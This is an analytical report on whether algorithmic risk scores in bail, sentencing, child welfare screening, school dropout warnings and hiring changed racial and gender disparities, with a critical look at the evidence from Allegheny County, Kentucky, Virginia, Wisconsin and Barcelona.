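### Why the effects differ

The colleges' algorithm had large effects partly because its output set the placement directly. It changed more than half of English placements, while the Dane County score increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 points. If each changed decision does equal good, a tool that changes a tenth as many decisions has a tenth of the average effect, and a trial needs about 100 times as many people to detect it. The colleges' algorithm was also compared with a weaker alternative, a test score that leaves out years of school grades. The Dane County judge already had the criminal history behind the score, a police account of the incident and sometimes information about the person's job and family.

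The choice of cut-off also affected the results. College administrators chose theirs to keep pass rates steady, and this opened college-level courses to more students in every group. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail for 36 percent of the people whose scores the judge did not see, but the judge set it for only 25 percent of them. A higher threshold for recommending bail might have reversed the finding about needless bail, even with the same predictions.

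The consequences of a generous or harsh cut-off depend on the decision. A student the algorithm places too high may fail a course, while a defendant flagged needlessly may have to find bail money or stay in jail. Colleges can add places in an English course, so one group's gain need not take places from another. A selective university has a limited number of places, so an applicant who benefits from a higher score may displace someone else.

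The court trial's sample size limits what it can show about race in particular. A trial like Dane County's would need about 16,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the complete removal of a 3.9-point racial gap in cash bail. The published data cover 1,891, and the full trial enrolled roughly 4,700 cases.

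## Before and after the Allegheny screening tool

The trials in Colorado and Dane County were too small to detect modest changes in racial gaps. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far more data. About 13.5 percent of its 1.2 million residents are Black, but roughly half of its child maltreatment reports involve a Black child. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for all its hotline staff in August 2016 without running a trial, so researchers have to compare decisions made before and after that date.

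### The score and the default

Pennsylvania law requires agencies to investigate every report of abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85 percent of the total, so the tool can affect only these reports.

Before 2016, staff could search the county's linked records for everyone named in a report, but had little guidance on how to use what they found. The tool draws on the same records, including earlier reports, court and jail records, other county services and the child's birth record. It does not use race. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the tool predicts, for each child in the household, whether a court will order the child's removal within two years if staff investigate. Staff see only the highest score in the household, from 1 to 20. The first version also predicted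 whether someone would report the child again, and showed whichever of the two scores was higher.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. This is misleading, because the tool predicts removal from the home.

Unlike the Colorado tool, the Allegheny tool sets default decisions. If a score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" label instead of a number. The default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision to screen the family out. In 2018 the county added a low-risk label, which recommends screening out low-scoring families without young children. Staff can override this recommendation without approval. The investigators who visit homes never see the score.

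The high-risk default seems likely to widen the racial gap. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool put 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children in its "mandatory" category between August 2016 and May 2018. Whether the gap did widen depends on how staff treated those same families before they had the tool.

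### Comparing two groups over time

If investigations of Black families fall after an agency adopts a tool, the cause may instead be a change in staffing, budgets or the mix of reports. A difference-in-differences study addresses this by comparing the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose the investigation rate falls from 55 to 50 percent for Black families and from 44 to 43 percent for white families. The rates fell by 5 points and 1 point, so the gap narrowed by 4 points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that moved both rates equally, such as a shortage of investigators.

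The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Allegheny County used the tool for both groups, so the comparison can show how it changed the gap but not how it affected either group alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues applied this method to 79,725 neglect reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated these reports 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, with a standard error of 0.7. When they adjusted for the type of allegation, who had called, the number and ages of the children and the tool's score, the initial gap was 6.4 points, and introducing the tool narrowed it by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

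The unwarranted part of the gap fell from between 8.8 and 10.5 points to between 6.2 and 7.2 points. So staff still treated Black and white families with the same apparent risk differently, but less so than before.

The largest change was among families with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or 65 percent. This suggests that staff had been screening out white families whose histories would have led them to investigate a Black family. The default then pushed them to investigate both. If the default caused most of this drop, an agency that only shows staff a score may not get the same result, and Rittenhouse and colleagues warn against assuming that it would.

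The timing of the change is less clear. In annual data, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 but rebounded in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. In quarterly data, the gap happened to be unusually small just before the tool came into use, so a comparison with that quarter seems to show no effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before the tool, which supports their method, but the quarterly estimates are noisy.

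They also say that, to the best of their knowledge, the county changed nothing else about screening at the time. But an earlier evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), describes several changes that accompanied the tool's full introduction in December 2016. The county had required staff to visit any home with a child under 7 before closing a report, and it lowered that age to 4. It also began requiring these visits for home-schooled children and for families with at least four uninvestigated reports in two years, and it gave the staff who take calls a bigger role in recommending decisions. These changes may have affected Black and white families differently, so a before-and-after study measures the combined effect of the tool and these other changes.

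### Abuse reports as a comparison

For removals to foster care, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also compare neglect reports with abuse reports. Staff must investigate every abuse report, whatever its score, so the tool could not change which of these families an investigator visited. If the county had trained its investigators in 2016 to treat families more equally, for example, the racial gap in removals should have narrowed after both kinds of report. If it narrowed only after neglect reports, the change in screening is the more likely cause.

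The table shows the simplest version of this calculation, using reports from 2015 onwards. Each gap is the percentage-point difference between Black and white families in how often a child left home within three months. The figures are calculated from the published regression.

| Type of report | Gap before the tool | Gap after the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 3.9 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| Abuse | 2.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
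| Difference | | | −1.6 |

The last figure differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding. With adjustments for the details of each report, the estimated reduction was 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the original gap. The standard error was 0.9, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change. The simpler comparison, which excludes abuse reports, gives a similar but more precise estimate, a reduction of 1.9 points.

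The comparison with abuse reports removes the effect of county-wide changes in how investigators and courts behave, but not the effect of the new rules on home visits, because those rules applied to the same neglect reports as the tool. It also can't help with the estimate for screening decisions, since every abuse report was investigated throughout.

### Whether staff made fewer mistakes

A smaller gap could still leave everyone worse off, as it did in the invented example where an agency investigated more of group B. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked for changes in two kinds of error. They counted a screened-out report as a false negative if a child from it entered foster care within six months. They counted an investigation as a false positive if no child entered foster care in that time or, on another definition, if the investigator substantiated none of the allegations.

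| Share of neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a child removed | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no child removed | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The paper calls these figures error rates, but they appear to be shares of all neglect reports, not of safe families or of endangered families. The difference matters because an agency can reduce the shares in the last two rows by investigating fewer families. But missed cases also fell for both races, which would be surprising if staff had only become more reluctant to investigate.

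Some of the fall in missed cases could have come from a general decline in removals, because under these definitions a child counts as missed only if a court removes them. For abuse reports, where the tool did not affect who was investigated, the paper's figures imply that removals within six months fell by about 25 percent for white families and 20 percent for Black families. Missed cases after neglect reports fell by no more than that, 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families. Removals within three months of an abuse report show no such decline, so it is unclear how much weight this comparison deserves. But missed cases fell only among families with high scores, where the default applies, and a general decline in removals should have reduced them at lower scores too.

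The fall in needless investigations after neglect reports is harder to dismiss, because fewer removals would have raised the number of investigations that ended without one. That number did rise after abuse reports.

The improvement was not uniform, because investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common among the highest-scoring families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this added burden is probably justified, because a visit can bring services that make removal unnecessary. The study by Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey described in the first section gives this view some support, because it examined the threshold for this tool's high-risk default.

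All these measures depend on removals or on investigators' conclusions, so they reflect any bias in those decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that investigators do not see the score, so the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they remove a child needlessly. This is a reasonable argument for comparing the figures over time, but it does not make the figures for Black and white families comparable.

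### Did the county just investigate more white families?

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group that often criticizes the tool, accepts that an early evaluation showed a smaller racial disparity at one decision point, but objects to how the disparity shrank. A gap can close because an agency investigates more white families, which does not help Black families.

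The county commissioned the evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford researchers who had no part in building the tool. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months, when it could score a family only if the county already had a record of one of the children. The table gives their unadjusted results.

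| Outcome | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 43.7% | 42.9% | 53.1% | 50.3% |
| Of those investigated: further action, or a new report within 60 days | 39.3% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Of those screened out: a new report within 60 days | 16.0% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

The objection fits the second row. The gap in the rate of further action or new reports after an investigation shrank from 8 points to about 1, entirely because the rate rose for white children. Staff investigated slightly fewer white children than before, so the increase is not a sign that they had begun to visit white families indiscriminately.

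In the first row, by contrast, the gap in investigations narrowed from 9.4 to 7.4 points because the rate for Black children fell by 2.8 points, while the rate for white children hardly changed.

The regressions by Rittenhouse and colleagues allow a similar calculation over a longer period. Each gives the change in the investigation rate for white families and the additional change for Black families, which add up to the total change for Black families. Without adjustments, the rate fell by 0.65 points for white families and by an additional 3.34 points for Black families, so the total fall for Black families was 3.99 points. The other rows repeat this sum with different adjustments.

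| Adjustments | Change, white families | Change, Black families | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| Year and season | +2.5 | −0.8 | −3.3 |
| Year, season and details of the report | +1.0 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| The same plus the tool's score, from 2013 | +1.4 | −1.7 | −3.1 |

The gap narrows by a similar amount in each row, but for different reasons. In the first row, the whole reduction comes from fewer investigations of Black families. In the second, about three-quarters of it comes from more investigations of white families.

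This happens because year effects give each calendar year its own baseline. Only 2016 includes months both before and after the tool's launch, so the estimate for white families in the second row depends on comparing the early and late months of that one year. Most of the late months fall in the launch period that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince left out as unrepresentative. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The estimate in the first row uses every year and is much more precise, but it includes any long-term drift in investigation rates as part of the tool's effect.

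None of the four versions shows a rise in investigations of Black families. The Stanford figures, which cover a short period before and after the launch, are closer to the first row than to the second. So the claim that the gap closed only because staff investigated more white families is probably wrong for the tool's first years.

The tool may not have spared Black families investigations. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that investigation rates were already falling before the tool was introduced, fastest for Black children, and that the fall largely stopped when it arrived. They say that rates might have dropped below the observed levels without the tool. If so, the tool increased investigations of Black families, and the gap might have narrowed further without it. This argument relies on the strong assumption that a 19-month trend would have continued for another year and a half. That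 assumption conflicts with the one behind the difference-in-differences estimate, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is right.

The size of the narrowing also depends on how researchers prepare the records. In Cheng and colleagues' original figures (see the first section), the gap narrowed by 2.3 points while investigation rates for both races rose by about 10 points. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of their identification numbers were faulty and gave them better data. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected version, the investigation rate went from 50.5 to 50.2 percent for Black children and from 42.7 to 43.1 percent for white children. The large rise disappeared, and the gap narrowed by only 0.7 points.

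The objection is stronger for the later version of the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with those reported before the county had any tool. The investigation rate rose by about 2 points overall. It rose for both Black and white children, but the gap narrowed, so it must have risen more for white children. Most of the increase was among children covered by the high-risk default. The researchers could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of COVID-19 and other policy changes.

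The county's summary, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), reports that the investigation gap shrank by 32 percent in that comparison, but does not mark the result as statistically significant.

### Who gained from better choices

The first Stanford evaluation found that accuracy improved mainly for white children. It estimated that about 24 more children a month had an investigation that led to further action or a new report, and almost all of them were white. For Black children, an initial improvement faded over time. Among Black children who were screened out, the rate of new reports rose slightly, from 15.6 to 17 percent, though this change was statistically significant in only some of the adjusted analyses.

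Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" across racial groups. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) calls the results somewhat disappointing for people who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy, but says they did not support fears of wider disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that missed cases fell by twice as large a percentage for white families as for Black families. If the investigations help children, white children gained more from the change in screening even though the gap in investigations narrowed.

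### What staff changed about the tool's choices

Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county had investigated every family the tool rated high risk and no others, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff made with the tool. The corrected figures are 17.9 and 7.1 points, so the gap was still smaller in the staff's decisions.

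The 20-point gap is for a tool-only system, which the county does not use. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to citing the gap as an effect of introducing the tool. In the corrected data, the relevant comparison is a gap of 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points afterwards. Cheng and colleagues were worried instead that a county might later automate the decisions, perhaps to save money, and their result is a good reason not to do so.

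The comparison also depends on the choice of cut-off, as well as the tool's ranking. In the corrected data, the tool-only rule would have investigated about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47 percent. A stricter cut-off would have produced a different racial gap. But the cut-off is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the rule and staff, because the rule would have investigated Black children at 1.36 times the rate for white children, compared with 1.16 times for staff.

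The correction reversed one result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51 percent of children and staff using it for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate. Accuracy here also meant predicting removal, which staff were not trying to do.

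A technical fault that caused the software to show some incorrect scores for a time allowed a more direct test of whether staff follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied this period in 2020, and Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise the findings. Staff decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the family's records and the caller's account, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The fault affected only a small fraction of reports, and most of the incorrect scores were close to the right ones. The findings are therefore little evidence of what staff would do with a score that was badly wrong, or biased in a way they could not detect from the records.

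### Objections to the design

The ACLU worked on its audit with HRDAG (2023), the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights questions. Besides the household rule and the choice of predicted outcome discussed earlier, they object to inputs that stay with a family permanently. HRDAG reports concerns, shared by the US Department of Justice, that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A record of using a county service remains after a parent's circumstances improve. The county also has uneven information about families, because one that pays for private treatment may leave no record in its systems.

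The before-and-after studies do not answer this objection because they compare Black and white families and do not estimate effects on disabled parents. A tool could narrow the racial gap while making investigations more common for disabled parents of every race. An audit of the inputs can't show whether staff investigate disabled parents more often than they did when they read the same records without a score. To find out, someone would have to repeat the difference-in-differences study with disability in place of race.

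Similar concerns led Oregon to stop using its algorithm and California to abandon plans for one. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center raised questions about reliability and racial disparity in several places.

### Who produced the evidence

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the 2026 study with Rittenhouse, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it. They also disclose interests in a company that sells data analysis. Rittenhouse discloses no such role. The conflict of interest is a reason for an independent team to repeat the work, though it does not make the estimates wrong and the study is open about its methods. The county lets outside researchers apply for the data.

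The county has tended to present the evidence as favourably as possible. The Allegheny County DHS research summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports reductions of 83 percent in the investigation gap among the highest-risk families and 73 percent in the removal gap. These figures seem to come from earlier drafts of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The published version reports reductions of 65 and 48 percent.

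The county says it still uses the tool. Other agencies might not get the same results even if they copied it exactly, because Allegheny County had no structured risk assessment before 2016. About two-thirds of US states already use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment form that staff fill in by hand, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). The Allegheny studies do not compare a predictive score with that form, which is the alternative in those states.

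## Before and after risk scores in courts and other agencies

Few agencies have before-and-after results as encouraging as Allegheny County's. When courts, schools and other child welfare agencies adopted risk scores, the benefits were often small or short-lived, and in Kentucky white defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same score.

### Kentucky's bail reform

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail and recommended that they not demand money from anyone rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reports her finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more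 than half of this increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits.

Total releases rose much less, presumably because many people whom judges released without payment would otherwise have paid to get out. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and arrests before trial increased. So the reform spared some people a payment or a stay in jail, but there is little sign that judges became better at telling who was a risk.

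The main weakness of this comparison is that the law made several changes at once and also affected whom the police arrested, so any of its provisions could have caused a break in the trend in June 2011. The later fading is also hard to interpret, because Kentucky replaced its score with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation introduced in June 2011. Judges already had access to risk levels before then, and the way those levels were calculated stayed the same. Only defendants with low or moderate scores got the new recommendation, so Albright compared the change in their bail with the change for high-risk defendants.

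The recommendation raised the share of defendants who got bail without a money condition by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants (standard error 2.1) and 9.4 points for Black defendants (standard error 3.7). Before the law, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although the recommendation was the same for both.

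If Kentucky judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. In Allegheny County, by contrast, following the score automatically would have produced a wider racial gap than staff decisions did. Human discretion therefore does not always protect disadvantaged groups from the effects of a score.

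Albright attributes the difference mainly to variation between judges, rather than to individual judges overriding the recommendation more readily for Black defendants. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for any defendant.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges respond to the recommendation by sparing an extra 20 percent of each group from money bail. Another county has 50 of each, and its judges spare an extra 5 percent of each group. Across both counties, the share spared money bail rises by 14.6 percentage points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants. This gap appears even though no judge treated the races differently, and an auditor who looked at either county alone would not find it.

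Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less protection from blame. That is a guess about motives, but whatever the motive, training judges to treat defendants alike would not close a gap that comes from judges in some courthouses ignoring the recommendation.

Some judges may not have looked at risk levels until the law required it, in which case part of the estimated effect came from the score and not from the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges used the levels in about 81 percent of cases before the law. A revised version, Albright (2025), lowers the estimated effect in borderline cases from about 50 percent to between 30 and 40 percent, and no longer lists the racial difference among its main findings. The racial comparison also assumes that the law's effect on arrests did not change the mix of low-risk defendants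 differently for Black and white defendants.

In these figures, more Black defendants avoided money bail with the recommendation than without it, and the gap widened because white defendants gained more. Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the recommendation left Black defendants worse off.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) mainly argue that a tool's effects depend on how judges use it. Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. For nonviolent crimes, the score is meant to identify people who could safely receive an alternative to prison or jail.

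Stevenson and Doleac's full study of Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), compares sentences and reoffending before and after the state adopted risk scores. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, so the tool shifted punishment between defendants more than it reduced the total. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Other changes in crime or sentencing between the two periods could have hidden a modest benefit.

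Age is part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score. But judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they see them as less to blame, and they remained lenient when those defendants had high scores.

Suppose a court has 100 young defendants, each with a 50 percent chance of reoffending, and 100 older ones, each with a 30 percent chance, and will imprison 100 people. If prison prevents the offences they would have committed, choosing at random prevents about 40 offences. Choosing by risk means imprisoning all the young defendants, which prevents about 50. Judges who refuse to count youth against anyone would lose this gain of about 10 offences, unless the score also separates riskier from safer people of the same age.

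The judges had an aim that the score did not include, and strict compliance would have put more young people in prison, so not all of this should be counted as failure to use a good tool. Stevenson and Doleac point out that studies that treat every departure from predicted risk as an error may exaggerate how badly judges predict. This applies less to the re-runs of New York bail decisions, because bail there is not supposed to depend on how much a defendant deserves punishment.

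Albright writes that Stevenson and Doleac's results also indicate that judges, in overriding the scores, may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. Differences between courtrooms may again explain part of this gap. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the scores, and a survey found the judges divided over whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing.

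### Child welfare investigations in 121 counties

Most studies of risk scores cover one court or county, but *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers about a million child maltreatment investigations in 121 counties across eight states. Agencies in these counties used scores only after an investigation had begun, to help staff decide whether to confirm maltreatment. A confirmation can lead to anything from counselling to the permanent loss of a child.

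The most common tool predicted whether the agency would confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. When the predicted risk was above 50 percent, staff usually examined the evidence again and a supervisor reviewed the file. Eiermann matched investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. Matched investigations were from the same county and involved the same type of allegation and children of the same race and sex.

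The confirmation rate fell by 0.8 percentage points overall, or about 4 percent of its usual level. The table gives this estimate by group, along with two checks. One leaves out the two months on each side of the adoption date, when staff may have been getting used to the tool. The other uses a false adoption date a year before each county's real one, so it should show no effect.

| Children | Main estimate | Without the months around adoption | False adoption date |
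|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Black | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children but not white children, though the evidence for a racial difference is weak. The estimate for Black children is statistically significant and the estimate for white children is not, but the two differ by only 0.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.4. In the first check, the effect for Black children disappears and confirmations of white children rise. In the second, confirmations of Hispanic children rise by 1.3 points in a year when no tool was introduced, which suggests that other factors can change their rate by as much as the estimated effect.

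The evidence about poor families is less direct than the paper's abstract implies. Eiermann could not obtain the real scores, so he built his own from children's age, sex and history with the agency. Among the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points (standard error 0.7). These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. This suggests that some poor families faced more intervention, but the study does not estimate the effect on poor families as a group.

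The results by risk are also hard to reconcile with the overall fall of 0.8 points. The estimates for each tenth of the children, weighted equally, average to a rise of about 0.3 points. Some discrepancy is to be expected because Eiermann matched and modelled the groups separately, but one this large makes it unclear whether confirmations fell at all. A separate analysis gives some support for a fall, since it found a drop close to the adoption date.

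Eiermann did not use counties without a tool as a comparison because they differed from the adopting counties in too many ways. But states usually introduced a tool everywhere at once, so another state policy from the same year could have affected the results. Even a real fall in confirmations could mean that staff stopped confirming allegations against safe families or that they dismissed more cases of real abuse.

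The study found no sign that the tools prevented later maltreatment. Confirmed maltreatment within a year of an investigation rose by 1.3 points after adoption, but it rose by the same amount after the false adoption date, so the tools probably did not cause the increase. According to Eiermann, more places have abandoned these tools than adopted them since late 2018, usually because of doubts about long-term results.

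Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied an earlier stage, hotline screening, in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limit, teams could see a family's score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With full adjustments, access to the score lowered the investigation rate for the lowest-risk reports by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3. The effects faded over time, even though staff consulted the score more often.

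The morning and afternoon meetings are not ideal to compare because they differed in ways that had little to do with the score. After the launch, teams investigated 48 percent of reports in the morning and 37 percent in the afternoon. The paper calls its method difference-in-differences, but also says such a comparison was impossible because unreliable time records did not show which earlier meetings took place in the morning. It gives no separate effects by race or income, and the county had no record of race for 44 percent of children. Fewer visits to low-risk families would be welcome, but these data do not show which families benefited.

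### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin gives schools predictions of which students are likely to drop out, so that teachers can help those students early. Being selected is meant to help the student, as it was meant to help patients in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to test whether the warnings raised graduation rates.

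The predictions ranked students well by risk. To test whether they helped, the researchers compared students whose scores were just above or below the cut-off for a higher-risk label. Such students are nearly identical apart from the label. The warnings may have raised graduation by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

This comparison measures only the label's effect on students near the cut-off. If a school responded to its scores by improving teaching for everyone, students on both sides of the cut-off would benefit, and the comparison would not detect that benefit. It would also not detect an effect on students with very high scores, whose teachers may have known they were struggling without the label.

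Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about students' schools and districts. Suppose 30 percent of students drop out at one school and 2 percent at another. An accurate score will mostly pick students from the first school, but the two dropout rates already show where help is needed. Schools with many at-risk students are also often short of tutors and counsellors, and a warning does not provide the money to hire them.

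### Where the gains were lost

An audit of the score alone would have missed most of these problems. In Kentucky, an audit based on the score's recommendations would have predicted a 3.3-point racial gap in money bail, about a third of the gap that judges produced. It could not have predicted that judges would lose interest in the score, because a score can stay just as accurate while its influence on decisions disappears. Usage figures are not enough either, since staff in the western county opened the score more often as its effect shrank.

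Some problems were visible earlier. An auditor in Virginia who saw that being young raised the score could have asked judges whether they were willing to punish people more for their youth. In Wisconsin, an auditor could have checked how much of the difference in risk was between schools rather than between students in the same school. That would have shown how little the individual scores added, but not whether the schools had any help to offer.

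Uneven overrides are easier to detect than most of the effects in these studies. An agency needs only the score, the decision, the person's group and the office that made the decision. It can then compare people with the same score, first within each office and then across all of them. Kentucky's courts already held most of this information when the gap appeared in 2011.

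## Audits of selection records in cities and under hiring law

Most equity audits are simpler than a trial or a before-and-after study. An auditor uses an organisation's existing records to calculate the share of each group that was selected, then compares the shares. New York City requires audits of this kind for some hiring software. Barcelona's employment service gave an auditor five years of records, and Amsterdam shared results from a welfare fraud model with journalists.

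### The impact ratio

Audits usually summarize such records with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an invented example in which a tool that screens job applications passes 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84.

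Auditors often compare this ratio with 0.80, the four-fifths benchmark from US federal guidelines of 1978. They treat a lower ratio as a sign that the process may disadvantage a group. The benchmark is a rule of thumb and does not determine whether an employer has broken the law.

The benchmark does not account for sample size. If the tool really gave white and Black applicants the same chance of passing, a gap as large as the one in the example would arise by luck less than 1 percent of the time, but the ratio of 0.84 still meets the benchmark. The tool passes 7 of 17 Native American women, and the ratio of their pass rate to that of white men is 0.79, which is below the benchmark. If one more of the 17 had passed, the ratio would be 0.90.

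The result also depends on whether the auditor compares pass rates or rejection rates. If a tool passes 95 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants, the impact ratio is again 0.84, but the tool rejects Black applicants at four times the rate of white applicants. And because the ratio ignores who is qualified, it can't show whether a disparity is unwarranted.

### Barcelona's employment service

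Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. For each vacancy, one analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

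Men and women were hired at nearly equal rates overall. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of the people hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant. But Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' final decisions, so the hiring figure probably comes from incomplete records.

Larger gaps appear in the shortlists.

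| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work but worse in better-paid and full-time work. The gap also varied with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3 percent of men and 10.4 percent of women, a ratio just below 0.80. In the younger age groups, the ratio was between 0.87 and 0.94.

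The records cover several stages, so an auditor can see where in the process a gap opens. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted, so matched women reached the shortlist at less than half the rate of matched men. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7 percent of matched candidates to 75.6 percent of those shortlisted. That implies an impact ratio of about 0.78 for men, so an auditor who applied the benchmark consistently would flag healthcare as well.

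The records are much less useful for explaining the gaps, because they contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. Analysts shortlisted people with degrees about 40 percent less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Most of the candidates with degrees were women, so a preference against overqualified candidates could account for some of the difference between men and women.

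Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts decide whom to match with a vacancy. But the paper also suggests that shortlisting rates fell over time because people sent more applications, which implies that candidates had some say in which jobs they were considered for.

TalentClue's owner did not tell the city or the audit team how the platform matches and ranks candidates. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records when they do so, which keywords they use or whom the search leaves out. The gap could come from the ranking, the analysts, the employers or the mix of candidates. The audit also did not compare these results with those of analysts working without TalentClue, so it cannot show whether the platform made outcomes better or worse for women.

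Missing and inconsistent data add to the uncertainty. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24 percent of records lack the candidate's gender, but also that there are more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave only about 3 percent with no gender recorded. The paper also reports that 0.077 percent of the 242 candidates from outside the EU reached an employer. One person out of 242 is already 0.4 percent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

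Non-binary candidates had 285 entries, of which about 10 (3.51 percent) led to shortlisting. At the men's rate of 11.89 percent, about 34 would have. Some people may account for many entries each, which would make this evidence weaker than if each entry came from a different person.

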